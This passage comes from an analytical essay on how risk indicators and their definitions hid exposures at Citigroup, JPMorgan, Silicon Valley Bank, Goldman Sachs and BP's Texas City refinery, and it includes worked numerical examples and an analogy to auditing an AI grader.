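The committee's three figures add up to $56 billion, which differs from the Commission's total of $55 billion because of rounding. The bank also split the same $43 billion into $18 billion of tranches and $25 billion of commercial paper.

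On 15 October, the committee had every number it needed, but the presentation used the phrase "total subprime exposure" only for the $13 billion, which it said had fallen slightly since the previous quarter. It listed the other $43 billion as an addition. A director reading quickly could have come away with the same impression as an investor, although a director, unlike an investor, could have added the two numbers.

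Investors had no such chance. According to the SEC, while Citigroup was preparing its 1 October announcement, an officer of the investment bank noticed that listeners might take $13 billion for the whole exposure. Someone in investor relations replied that the bank had no choice but to let them, since it had never discussed the super-senior tranches. The officer then suggested deleting a passage about the highest-rated tranches to avoid questions. The final script said that Citigroup kept most of those tranches but gave no amount. If this account is accurate, some staff knew that the definition was misleading people and kept using it.

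Citigroup paid a $75 million penalty. According to CFO magazine, the SEC claimed that the finance chief, Gary Crittenden, and another executive, Arthur Tildesley, had repeatedly received information about the full exposure. Crittenden paid $100,000 and Tildesley paid $80,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

At the hearing, Angelides asked Bushnell whether it was fair to say that the chief executive and the board had not known about the puts and super-senior holdings before September 2007. Bushnell replied, "I think that's fair." Thomas Maheras, who had co-headed the investment bank, thought he had heard about them in August and passed the information up immediately. Both accounts are compatible with the SEC's if the April and July documents reached the finance chief but no one more senior. Bushnell also told Angelides that the answer depended on "the definition of exposure" and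 on what managers thought they could lose.

Prince defended that definition in his written answers. He believed he had attended the 15 October committee meeting, but he had not prepared or reviewed the presentation. When he reread it, he thought it was consistent with a view that subprime exposure was $13 billion, because people inside and outside the bank saw the super-senior positions as fundamentally different from those already losing money. In prepared testimony reported by HuffPost, he said that neither his chief risk officer nor any senior banker or trader had seen a material risk of loss in the super-senior positions until October 2007. This may explain why managers kept the positions, but it is a poor reason for leaving them out of an exposure figure, since a board looks at exposure partly in case the loss estimates are wrong.

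Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, testified that he did not recall knowing before September 2007 that Citigroup had kept the tranches. He was not a member of the audit and risk committee, did not recall reviewing its presentation and was not on the October call with investors. Rubin had earlier recommended that Citigroup take more risk, and he told the Commission that he had assumed it would manage the risk properly. He now proposed that regulators add a second capital requirement, based on simple measures rather than complicated models.

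In two examinations, the OCC (2008) reviewed the risk information that directors had received and how the CDO positions had arisen. It told the bank in a letter that risk management had "insufficient authority" and that the board had "no effective oversight role" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Bloomberg Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting*, 2011). Bushnell, however, testified that his department made the final decision in any dispute over limits.

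### The rules on adding up exposures

The Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, were the main international response to failures of this kind. They require a large bank to collect data on all its material exposures across the group, including those off the balance sheet, and to sort them by business line, legal entity, asset type and region. The bank must be able to do this quickly in a crisis and in answer to unexpected questions. Its reports must be accurate, comprehensive and clear, and its board is responsible for the systems behind them.

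The requirement to include off-balance-sheet exposures would have covered Citigroup's liquidity puts. Better computer systems alone would have helped less, because the July 2007 document already contained the $39 billion. A faster system would have delivered the figure sooner to the same people, who could still have excluded it.

The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that only two of 31 banks fully complied with its principles, but the test was strict. Supervisors scored each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle, and full compliance required a 4 on every one. Most banks scored 3 or 4 across the principles, and a 3 means only minor work remains. Still, there was no principle on which every bank scored 4, and one bank scored 1 for governance. The average scores for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, though the Committee thought tougher inspections might explain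 part of the decline.

Many of the banks ran old, separate computer systems and joined the results by hand. Several lacked common definitions, so their units could not easily combine data, and they could not trace a reported figure back to its source. Boards had often given the work too little money and attention. Some banks had widened their projects to cover more subsidiaries and newer risks, which delayed completion. Supervisors mostly responded with follow-up letters or demands for an independent review. They very rarely restricted a bank's business or required it to hold more capital, even when it had made little progress.

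Some banks thought they already complied while they were still in the middle of years-long data repairs. The Committee found that most of these banks saw the principles as narrower than their data problems. Some banks were still struggling with unexpected questions at the January 2026 review.

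## JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023: breached limits and changed models

At JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States in 2012, the main risk measures rose past their limits, whereas at UBS and Citigroup they had stayed low while the exposure grew. One JPMorgan investment unit breached its limits and loss thresholds more than 330 times in four months and lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, collapsed in March 2023 after breaching its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Both banks responded to some of the breaches by changing how they measured the risk.

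The fullest account of the JPMorgan losses is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed recordings of traders' phone calls, though several former London employees refused interviews. The bank set up its own task force, led by one of its senior executives. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, Gandel (2013) pointed out that the task force reached the same conclusions about the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that Dimon had already reached about himself.

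The losses came from the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The buyer of protection pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if there is a default. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge for its other credit risks. In January 2012, after a run of losses, the traders began selling large amounts of protection, partly to collect the premiums. The portfolio's net face value rose from $51 billion at the end of December to $157 billion at the end of March. Other traders nicknamed the unknown seller "the London Whale".

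### The VaR limit

On 9 January, the unit's VaR was $88 million against a limit of $95 million, and the whole bank's was $123 million against $125 million. Both figures covered one day at about 95% confidence. A week later the unit broke both limits, and the breach of the bank's limit lasted four days. Dimon and other top executives received notices. Irvin Goldman, who had just become the unit's chief risk officer, wrote to John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, that the traders were offsetting some positions but that, "most importantly", a new model would soon cut the relevant VaR by 44%.

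On 23 January, Dimon and Hogan approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million, each with the words "I approve". Dimon later told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in seconds. The unit's own limit rose to $105 million, but by 27 January the traders had exceeded that too. The new model took effect with that day's figures and lowered the unit's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The bank had considered reducing the unit's permanent limit to $70 million at the same time, but left it at $95 million.

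There was a reasonable case for replacing the old model. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 trading days a year, but Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who designed the new model, told the subcommittee that the bank had had no such days in the previous year. If the old model were correct and trading days were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million. Hagan had also started work months before the breach, and the bank said it wanted models that met new capital rules.

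But the replacement was not ready. Hagan had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to the manager of the traders whose risk it measured. He had no money for a database, so he entered data into spreadsheets by hand every day. The bank's model reviewers found problems and asked for plans to fix them, but approved the model before anyone had carried out the plans. JPMorgan normally ran an old and a new model side by side for several months, but this time it did only limited testing. The task force later found a calculation error that had probably halved the volatility in the model. Hagan said "wow" when the subcommittee told him how far the reading had dropped on the first day. The bank went back to the old model in May.

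The bank denied that it had changed the model to give its traders more room. Its task force found only some evidence that pressure from the unit had hurried the reviewers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the traders had wanted to end the breach and take more risk. An email from December 2011 supports that view. In it, the trading manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, proposed cutting the unit's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion to come from changing models and $2 billion from trading out of positions. The traders may still have been sincere, since they believed the bank's models exaggerated their risk.

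### An estimate of $6.3 billion

The bank also calculated a comprehensive risk measure, an estimate at 99% confidence of how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. The estimate was $2.0 billion on 4 January and $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then interrupted the calculation for five weeks. The next result, for positions held on 22 February, was $6.3 billion.

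Peter Weiland, the unit's senior market risk officer, received it on 2 March and told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". He later said he meant they were unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model research, replied on 7 March that the model had not changed and that the whole increase since January came from the traders selling another $33 billion of protection. Martin-Artajo disputed both the $33 billion and the model.

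The $6.3 billion estimate came close to the final loss partly by luck, because it described February's portfolio and the traders made very large trades in late March. Venkatakrishnan's explanation is better evidence than the close match that the unit should have acted, since anyone could have checked it by counting positions. According to the subcommittee, the unit could have prevented the late-March trades by acting on the result in early March.

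The bank applied the comprehensive measure to some of the positions and a different measure to the rest. Hagan then proposed sorting them in whatever way produced the lowest capital requirement. Colleagues phoned to warn him against putting this in emails. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split but barred him from moving a position afterwards.

### Other limits, and one that was missing

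Another limit capped how much the unit would lose if credit spreads, the annual cost of protection, rose by one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. For holdings the unit revalued daily, the limit was $5 million. The unit passed it on 6 January. Its exposure reached $10.5 million on 18 January and $18.7 million on 9 February, and by 17 April, the 71st day of the breach, it was almost twelve times the limit. When Goldman told the head of the unit, Ina Drew, about the breach in February, she replied, "I have no memory of this limit", and called it old and outdated. The unit had skipped its required reviews of limits between 2009 and 2011.

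Weiland objected that this measure assumed every spread moved by the same amount. Suppose that for each basis point spreads widen, the unit would lose $5 million on protection it has sold on safe companies and gain $1 million on protection it has bought on risky ones. The measure gives a net loss of $4 million. But if the risky companies' spreads usually move five times as far, the gain is also $5 million and the portfolio is balanced. The objection was reasonable, but adjusting for this difference works only if the two groups keep moving in that ratio, and by March the traders were worried that prices were no longer following historical patterns. JPMorgan's investment bank already used an adjusted version of the measure, which the unit could have adopted in January. JPMorgan introduced more detailed limits on 1 May, and the unit would have breached those too.

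Drew did act on one breach. On 22 March, the unit exceeded its limit on the loss it would take if spreads widened by 10%, a limit she considered especially important. She halted trading the next day. That prevented the portfolio from growing, but nobody ordered the traders to reduce it, and the breach lasted until the end of April. The unit's own model put the loss from such a widening at $145 million, while Venkatakrishnan's group calculated $245 million. On 29 March, the unit also exceeded its stress-test limit.

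The unit's loss thresholds should have been the simplest measure, because they used reported losses instead of a forecast. The threshold was $70 million for losses over one, five or twenty days. But when the bank added up losses over five days, it left out any day that had already exceeded the one-day threshold, to avoid penalising a business twice. If a desk lost $80 million, $20 million, $10 million, $90 million and $15 million on successive days, its real loss would be $215 million, but the five-day figure would be $45 million, which is below the threshold.

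The unit had no limits on the size of the portfolio or its holdings in any one market, although the investment bank had such concentration limits for the same instruments. In April, the unit had sold $836 billion of protection and bought $678 billion. Its net position in one index of American companies was $82 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index, so it could not sell quickly without moving the price against itself. Hogan told the subcommittee that the investment bank's concentration limits would have prevented positions of that size.

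The total of 330 breaches probably counts the same few breaches again each day, so it overstates the number of separate warnings. It also doesn't show who knew about them. Drew, Goldman and Hogan attended the board risk committee's meeting on 20 March, but nobody told the directors about the losses, the breaches or the trading strategy. Hogan said newspaper reports on 6 April about the size of the trades had surprised him.

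JPMorgan's written rules required a unit that breached a limit to reduce its exposure immediately unless it obtained an exception, but Dimon told the subcommittee that a breach was meant to start a conversation. That can be sensible, because forced sales are expensive, but someone in the conversation needs the authority to cut the position. Weiland saw his job as describing risk, and said that enforcing limits was up to Drew, who also ran the business. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) blamed the unit's poor judgment, execution and escalation, as well as a lack of detailed limits. The unit later introduced 260 of these limits. The subcommittee doubted that they would help much, since managers had ignored or explained away breaches when there were only five measures.

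### Silicon Valley Bank's two measures of interest-rate risk

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. Most of these deposits were too large to be fully insured. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and customers began withdrawing their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed it.

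The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review, explains the two measures of interest-rate risk that Silicon Valley Bank used. Net interest income is the interest a bank expects to earn, minus the interest it expects to pay, usually over the next year. Economic value of equity (EVE) is the present value of all the money a bank expects to receive, minus the present value of all it expects to pay out. Managers recalculate both for different interest rates. A rise in rates appeared to help Silicon Valley Bank's income, because many of its loans had floating rates and most of its deposits paid no interest. The same rise reduced its EVE, because the bank would hold low-paying bonds for years.

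The board's risk appetite statement covered only net interest income, and only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over a year. It didn't cover a rise in rates, which is what happened. The bank also had limits on the economic value of equity (EVE), which it had been breaching since 2017. Reports of the breaches went to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew.

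The income measure also encouraged managers to take more risk. It showed that falling rates would hurt profits, so in March 2022 the bank began removing its hedges against rising rates.

### How an assumption about deposits changes the risk

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank dealt with its EVE breach by assuming its deposits would stay longer. Suppose, for example, that a bank has $100 billion of five-year fixed-rate bonds, $90 billion of deposits that pay no interest, and therefore $10 billion of equity. Rates then rise by two percentage points. The bonds now pay two points a year less than new ones, so over five years the bank forgoes about 10% of their value, or $10 billion.

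The deposits partly make up for this. Each year that customers leave $90 billion in the bank, it saves $1.8 billion by not borrowing that money elsewhere at a rate two percentage points higher. The table leaves out the smaller effects of discounting.

| Assumed time deposits stay | Loss on bonds | Gain from cheap deposits | Fall in EVE | Share of equity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $10 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.8 billion | 28% |
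| 2 years | $10 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 64% |
| They leave at once | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | 100% |

If the board's limit is a 30% fall, a bank that assumes two years seriously breaches it. If the bank assumes four years instead, it complies without selling any bonds. The error would be greatest in a run, when the last row applies.

Banks can't know in advance how long deposits will stay, which a specialist quoted in the trade magazine Bank Director called the real challenge in calculating EVE. Silicon Valley Bank had a consultant's study and its own analysis to support the change. But many of its deposits were recent, so it had little history to study, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner. The Federal Reserve called the new assumption counterintuitive. In November 2022, Fed supervisors told the bank that its interest-rate simulations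 were unreliable.

The bank treated its liquidity stress test similarly. The test estimated whether the bank could raise enough cash to cover withdrawals, and at the end of August 2022 it showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. The bank borrowed more and sought other sources of cash. In October, it also changed two sets of assumptions, which reduced its estimated cash need by roughly $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers had made these changes, but said that changing assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit. The revised test still assumed that a large part of the withdrawals would come after the first 30 days.

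The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision as well as the bank, so it had some interest in how readers divided the blame. It admitted that its supervisors had rated the bank's management of interest-rate risk satisfactory throughout. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 had already noted the EVE breach. A separate review by the Fed's inspector general, Federal Reserve OIG (2023), found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

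Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reported that the bank dropped EVE without explanation from its last annual report to investors, published two weeks before it failed. *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article in Risk.net, found that most American banks' disclosures also left out EVE and covered only earnings.

### When a new model is justified

A manager whose indicator is red can make it green by shrinking the position, raising the limit or changing the measure, and only the first reduces the risk. On 27 January 2012, JPMorgan's unit was using 139% of its $95 million VaR limit under the old model and 69% under the new one, with the same positions. The bank had set that limit under the old model. If it had halved the limit when the new model halved the reading, the unit would still have been at 139%. Because the limit stayed at $95 million,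 the traders could increase their measured risk by 44% before they reached it.

The subcommittee obtained figures from both models for later dates, which the table sets beside the size of the portfolio.

| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Net face value | $51 billion (end of December) | $157 billion (end of March) |
| VaR, new model | $66 million (27 January) | $68 million (6 April) |
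| VaR, old model | $132 million (27 January) | $192 million (6 April) |
| Unit's permanent VaR limit | $95 million | $95 million |

The old model may have overstated the level of risk, but it showed a 45% increase in ten weeks, while the new model showed almost none. Directors who saw all four rows could have asked why the portfolio had tripled without first deciding which model was right.

A bank sometimes has to change a model, and the new reading may be higher, as it was for most firms that updated their price histories in 2007. A lower reading can also be correct if the new model predicts losses better on data its designers did not use. A change deserves more suspicion when the people in breach request it during the breach, since any indicator can become less informative once people have to meet a target for it. The timing isn't proof, though, because a breach may be the first sign of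 a faulty model. JPMorgan introduced another VaR model later in 2012 that lowered its bank-wide figure by about 20%. The subcommittee saw this as part of a pattern, but the size of the reduction doesn't show whether the model was worse.

A board can judge a model change if it receives several months of readings from both the old and new models, alongside the position's face value, which no model affects. The record of the change should also show who asked for it, whether a limit was in breach at the time, and what happened to the limit afterwards. Any repairs the reviewers required need a date and a responsible person, because at JPMorgan nobody checked whether the unit had automated its spreadsheets. Directors need to see results under several alternatives for any assumption that nobody can test in advance, such as how long deposits will stay. Someone who does not report to the business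 should prepare the record, because at JPMorgan the traders' own analysts produced the lower figures.

The same comparison works for AI systems. Suppose a company allows its chatbot to get up to 5% of answers wrong and uses another AI model to grade them. The grader marks 70 answers out of 1,000 as wrong, which breaches the limit. The company then switches to a new grader, which marks only 40 of the same 70 as wrong. Staff can read the 30 answers on which the graders disagree. Assuming the other 40 are wrong, if 25 of the 30 turn out to be right, the error rate is 4.5% and the old grader was too strict. If 25 of the 30 turn out to be wrong, the rate is 6.5% and the chatbot is still in breach.

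## Banks that saw the exposure in time

Managers at some large firms began to worry about subprime mortgages in the middle of 2006, about a year before UBS's chairman saw a full figure for that bank's exposure. Selling or hedging was still cheap then. By the second quarter of 2007, hedging had become too expensive for firms that had waited. The early firms traded in the same markets as UBS and Citigroup, so their experience is the main evidence that risk reporting can work.

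### How supervisors compared eleven firms

The Senior Supervisors Group sent its eleven firms a long questionnaire and met their senior managers in November 2007 to ask what had and had not worked. The supervisors added what they knew from overseeing the firms, and in February 2008 they discussed the results with the industry, including five more firms. Their report did not name the better and worse performers. The supervisors warned in their covering letter that they had not studied every major firm and had relied mainly on discussions. They said only that certain practices "may be associated" with good or bad results.

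At the better firms, people in different units shared what they knew. Some of these firms lent directly to consumers, saw defaults rising, and used that information to limit the mortgage securities their CDO desks were stockpiling. At Citigroup, the mortgage and CDO groups never shared such information. Senior managers at the better firms also planned hedges for the firm's combined position. When each desk hedged for itself, several might rely on the same hedge without knowing it.

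The better firms also distrusted credit ratings on complex securities and employed specialists to examine the underlying loans. A few had their own valuation models for super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007, and these firms generally avoided large unexpected write-downs. After trading dried up, some ordered a desk to sell part of a holding just to find out the price. Suppose a desk values a $1 billion tranche at 100 cents on the dollar and sells $20 million of it at 85 cents. The desk loses $3 million on the sale, but the price suggests that it may be overvaluing the remaining $980 million by $147 million. Someone still has to judge whether one sale in a thin market gives a fair price.

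Firms that avoided large losses tended to look at the same position through several measures, including gross and net face value, VaR, stress tests and detailed daily profits. This helped only if the measures rested on different assumptions. At several firms that lost money, including UBS, VaR and the stress tests shared assumptions. The firms that avoided large losses could also change an assumption and recalculate quickly, for example to see what would happen if assets fell together. One firm recommended a 95% VaR as an early warning because losses exceed it about five times as often as a 99% VaR, which gives managers more occasions to ask questions.

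Some firms charged their desks for promises that might later require cash. In the Citigroup example, the hypothetical liquidity put earned $1.5 million a year on a $1 billion promise. If the bank's treasury had charged the desk $2.5 million a year for keeping cash available, the desk would have lost money on every put and had no reason to write more.

### Ten days of losses at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs's early decision is the best documented, because Senate investigators later published the bank's internal emails and questioned its executives. In mid-2006, the bank held a position that would lose money if subprime mortgages fell in value. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the investigators' report, put the position at $6 billion, much of it in contracts on the ABX index of subprime bonds. In September, Daniel Sparks, the head of the mortgage department, discussed with the traders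 whether to get out or double the bet, and they were still exposed in December.

Goldman's VaR gave little cause for alarm. At the end of 2006, it was $14 million for the mortgage department and about $119 million for all the bank's trading. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, later testified that the position was within the bank's limits and that managers had been comfortable with it. According to *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, they changed their minds because of the daily profit and loss. Goldman revalued almost everything it held at market prices every day, and Viniar read the result personally.

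Some of the losses came from a mismatched hedge. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, a trader explained that the desk had offset its index position by betting against individual mortgage bonds. These weren't the bonds in the index, and from November the two sides moved by different amounts, sometimes in different directions. Suppose a desk holds $1 billion of the index and has bet against $1 billion of individual bonds, so its net exposure is zero. If the index falls 3% and the bonds fall 1%, the desk loses $30 million on the index, gains $10 million on its bet against the bonds, and reports a $20 million loss that day.

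On 7 December, Sparks wrote to a senior executive that the traders had been too big and too stubborn and had made roughly nothing since they started. The email is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Footnote Exhibits*. According to Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months*, the traders had reported losses ten days in a row when Viniar called a meeting on 14 December.

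Viniar met with the people who ran the mortgage business, its traders, and staff from the independent risk and control departments. They reviewed the positions and did not reach a firm view of where the market was heading, but they decided to get "closer to home" by making the position smaller. Sparks told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the instruction was to reduce risk, not to bet in either direction. The day after the meeting, he told his team to cut its stock of risky loans and close losing positions. A summary of the meeting, listed in the subcommittee's hearing record, included the phrase "let's be aggressive distributing things".

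Ten losing days in a row were a reason to look, but weak evidence of a falling market. If gains and losses were equally likely and each day were independent, a desk would have such a run in about one year in nine. A bank with 20 desks would see at least one in most years. But a meeting takes little time even if the alarm is false, and this one could lead to a decision because Viniar had authority and did not work for the mortgage business. At JPMorgan in 2012, the risk officer who saw the breaches left enforcement to the head of the unit.

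Daily losses also have a serious weakness as a risk indicator, because they increase only when a position's price falls, not when the position grows. Goldman could have doubled its holding in a calm month without its daily losses rising. The indicator also depends on someone recording the fall in price. Goldman's losses appeared quickly in index contracts with visible prices, whereas UBS valued its super-senior tranches with a model and Citigroup recorded no losses on its super-senior tranches until autumn 2007. A company that has staff recheck a few answers from each of its AI tools every day would get a similar signal, but only for mistakes that staff can recognise, and only after the tools have started making them.

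*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that by February 2007 Goldman had a net position of about $10 billion that would gain from a fall in mortgages. Carl Levin, the senator who led the investigation, argued that this contradicted the bank's claim that it had only been offsetting its exposure. The Los Angeles Times' *Goldman played key role in mortgage meltdown, Senate investigators say* quoted a performance review in which Joshua Birnbaum, a trader, had written that the bank should "get VERY short". Viniar replied that residential mortgages had produced less than $500 million of net revenue in 2007, about 1% of the bank's total, and that the figure for 2007 and 2008 combined was negative.

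The December emails support Goldman's account of the first decision, whatever the traders planned later. But the bank then took an opposite position larger than the one it had considered too big. If house prices had recovered in 2007, an inquiry might now cite Goldman as a bank that panicked after ten bad days and bet against a sound market. Goldman also lost money on residential mortgages in 2008, when it was again exposed to a fall in the market, although it still valued its positions daily. The clients who bought its positions took on the risk it had shed.

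### Judging a bank by its losses

The supervisors already knew which firms had lost the most when they asked managers to explain their results. A manager whose firm did well is likely to remember its debates as vigorous and its limits as strict. Some of 2007's better performers may also have looked much worse a year later. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reports that most of the world's major financial institutions needed some form of assistance during the crisis.

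Eleven firms are also too few to separate useful practices from coincidences. Suppose five firms did well and six did badly, and investigators ask about 20 practices that make no difference, with each firm having an even chance of following each one. There is about a 74% chance that at least one practice will turn up in four or more of the successful firms and no more than two of the others. The supervisors had good reasons to expect their practices to help, but the comparison supports that expectation less than it appears to.

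Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, raises a more basic objection, that a large loss may follow from a reasonable gamble that everyone understood. In his view, risk managers have to measure risks, report them and keep the firm within the risks its leaders want, while the board and top management decide whether to take a known risk. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. If its managers had correctly calculated a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%, the expected return would have been 24.05%, a bet many investors would accept. If the real chance of the loss was 25%, the expected return was only 1.25% and the managers had made a terrible mistake. Stulz concludes that we cannot tell from the loss which case was true, since it could happen in either.

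That conclusion is too strong. The loss is 25 times as likely in the second case as in the first. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should now be about 96% confident that the managers misjudged the odds. But if only one fund in a hundred makes such a mistake, the same loss raises the probability to only about 20%. Stulz is right that a loss isn't proof, and the same is true of success, because a fund with a 25% chance of disaster will still have a good year three times out of four. Some of the firms that did well in 2007 may have been lucky.

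Stulz also lists failures that an investigator can identify without looking at the loss, such as ignoring a risk or not telling top management about it. UBS did both. Nobody had calculated its gross subprime exposure, so its board could not have knowingly accepted it. This would have been true even if house prices had kept rising. In the supervisors' 2009 interviews, several senior managers admitted that their firms had been taking different risks from the ones their boards thought they were taking.

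The early warnings also can't be dismissed as hindsight, at least where documents from the time record them. Goldman's emails show that a bank could recognise in December 2006 that its position was too large without knowing how the market would turn out, although they don't show that another bank would have avoided losses by copying Goldman's procedures.

### Evidence from 72 banks

A larger sample can help with the problem of luck. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine six facts about each company into an annual score, the risk management index. Four of the facts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one,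 whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

Tail risk here means the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which is an expected shortfall for the whole company. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans.

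Between 1995 and 2010, the same difference in the previous year's index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the statistical method. The average fall on the worst days was 4.7%, so a stronger risk function would correspond to a fall of 4.1% to 4.4%. That improvement is useful, but it would not have saved a bank with UBS's positions.

The evidence on mortgages themselves is weaker. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that companies with strong risk functions had held fewer private mortgage securities, which lack a government-sponsored guarantee. In the later version, this result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

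A cautious company may also choose both a powerful risk officer and safer investments, so the officer may not have caused the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture, and the link remained. A company could still become more cautious and change both at once. Their further tests suggest this does not explain the whole effect, though they acknowledge the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also found that companies hit hardest in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other companies did.

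The index describes people and committees, and none of its six parts records whether a company could add up its exposures. Citigroup had a large and formally independent risk department, but the bank's subprime total left out most of the exposure.

### What banks fixed first

In early 2009, twenty large financial firms assessed themselves against 188 recommendations from reports on the crisis, including the Senior Supervisors Group's own. The table shows some of the results the group published.

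| Topic | Firms claiming full alignment, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Governance policies | 20 |
| Board and management roles | 20 |
| Risk committee | 19 |
| Risk appetite | 13 |
| Concentration risk | 7 |
| New products | 7 |
| Monitoring of risks | 6 |

The supervisors agreed with the order but thought the scores too generous, partly because some firms gave themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned or half finished. They described many of the governance changes as "low-hanging fruit", since a firm can redraw its reporting lines without building new computer systems. Two-thirds of the firms said they could only partly estimate within hours their concentrations in a type of asset or their exposures to other institutions. One firm could total its exposure to a single large trading partner within a day, but during autumn 2008 it sometimes needed totals for a dozen or more. Some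 firms' main systems also left out trades that made up a disproportionate share of their measured exposure. Four years later, the Basel Committee's BCBS 239 principles addressed these weaknesses.

American law also required many banks to set up board risk committees after the crisis. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks forced to adopt one did not become less risky afterwards. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law had lower risk, especially if the committee's members knew more about risk. These results fit better with careful banks choosing to create committees than with committees reducing risk. In interviews, committee members said they actively questioned managers, but the tasks regulators required of them limited how much they could do this.

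## Key risk indicators and the BP Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured another 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. The rate mostly reflected everyday accidents such as falls, but BP also used it to judge the danger of fires and explosions.

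The public evidence comes mainly from two investigations. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, based *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. BP formed and paid for the panel at the Board's urging, but the two investigations agree about the injury rate.

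### Why the injury rate could not show the danger

While restarting a processing unit after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The vapour caught fire, probably from an idling truck. All of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

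BP's injury rate was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 such cases a year, a rate of 1.0. Managers enforce the use of handrails and seat belts, and the rate falls to 0.5. They also postpone repairs to gauges and relief valves, which doubles the chance of a major explosion from one in 50 a year to one in 25. The injury rate will stay at 0.5 until an explosion happens, and even then the official rate would not count anyone who died.

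In 2004, staff at BP's Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, but these rarely covered safety systems. A faulty gauge can let a tower overfill even when workers behave safely. Managers had blamed unsafe acts for 90% of the refinery's injuries in 2001, and they had some reason to think the risks of injuries and major accidents went together, since a careless workplace may have more accidents of every kind.

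### What BP's other figures showed

BP also collected figures on process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. A loss of containment is an escape of oil, gas or chemicals from the equipment meant to hold them.

| Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
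| Process-safety action items closed | 95% | | 79% |

Losses of containment rose by 208 in two years. If they were independent and their underlying rate was constant, the difference would seldom exceed about 60. Better reporting might explain part of the rise, though the refinery's 2005 business plan warned that staff were leaving some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences.

The backlog of overdue inspections was smaller in 2004 than in 2002, so a manager who watched only that number might have felt reassured too. The total did not show that, between 2003 and 2004, overdue inspections of storage tanks rose from 9 to 342 while those of relief valves fell from 565 to 263.

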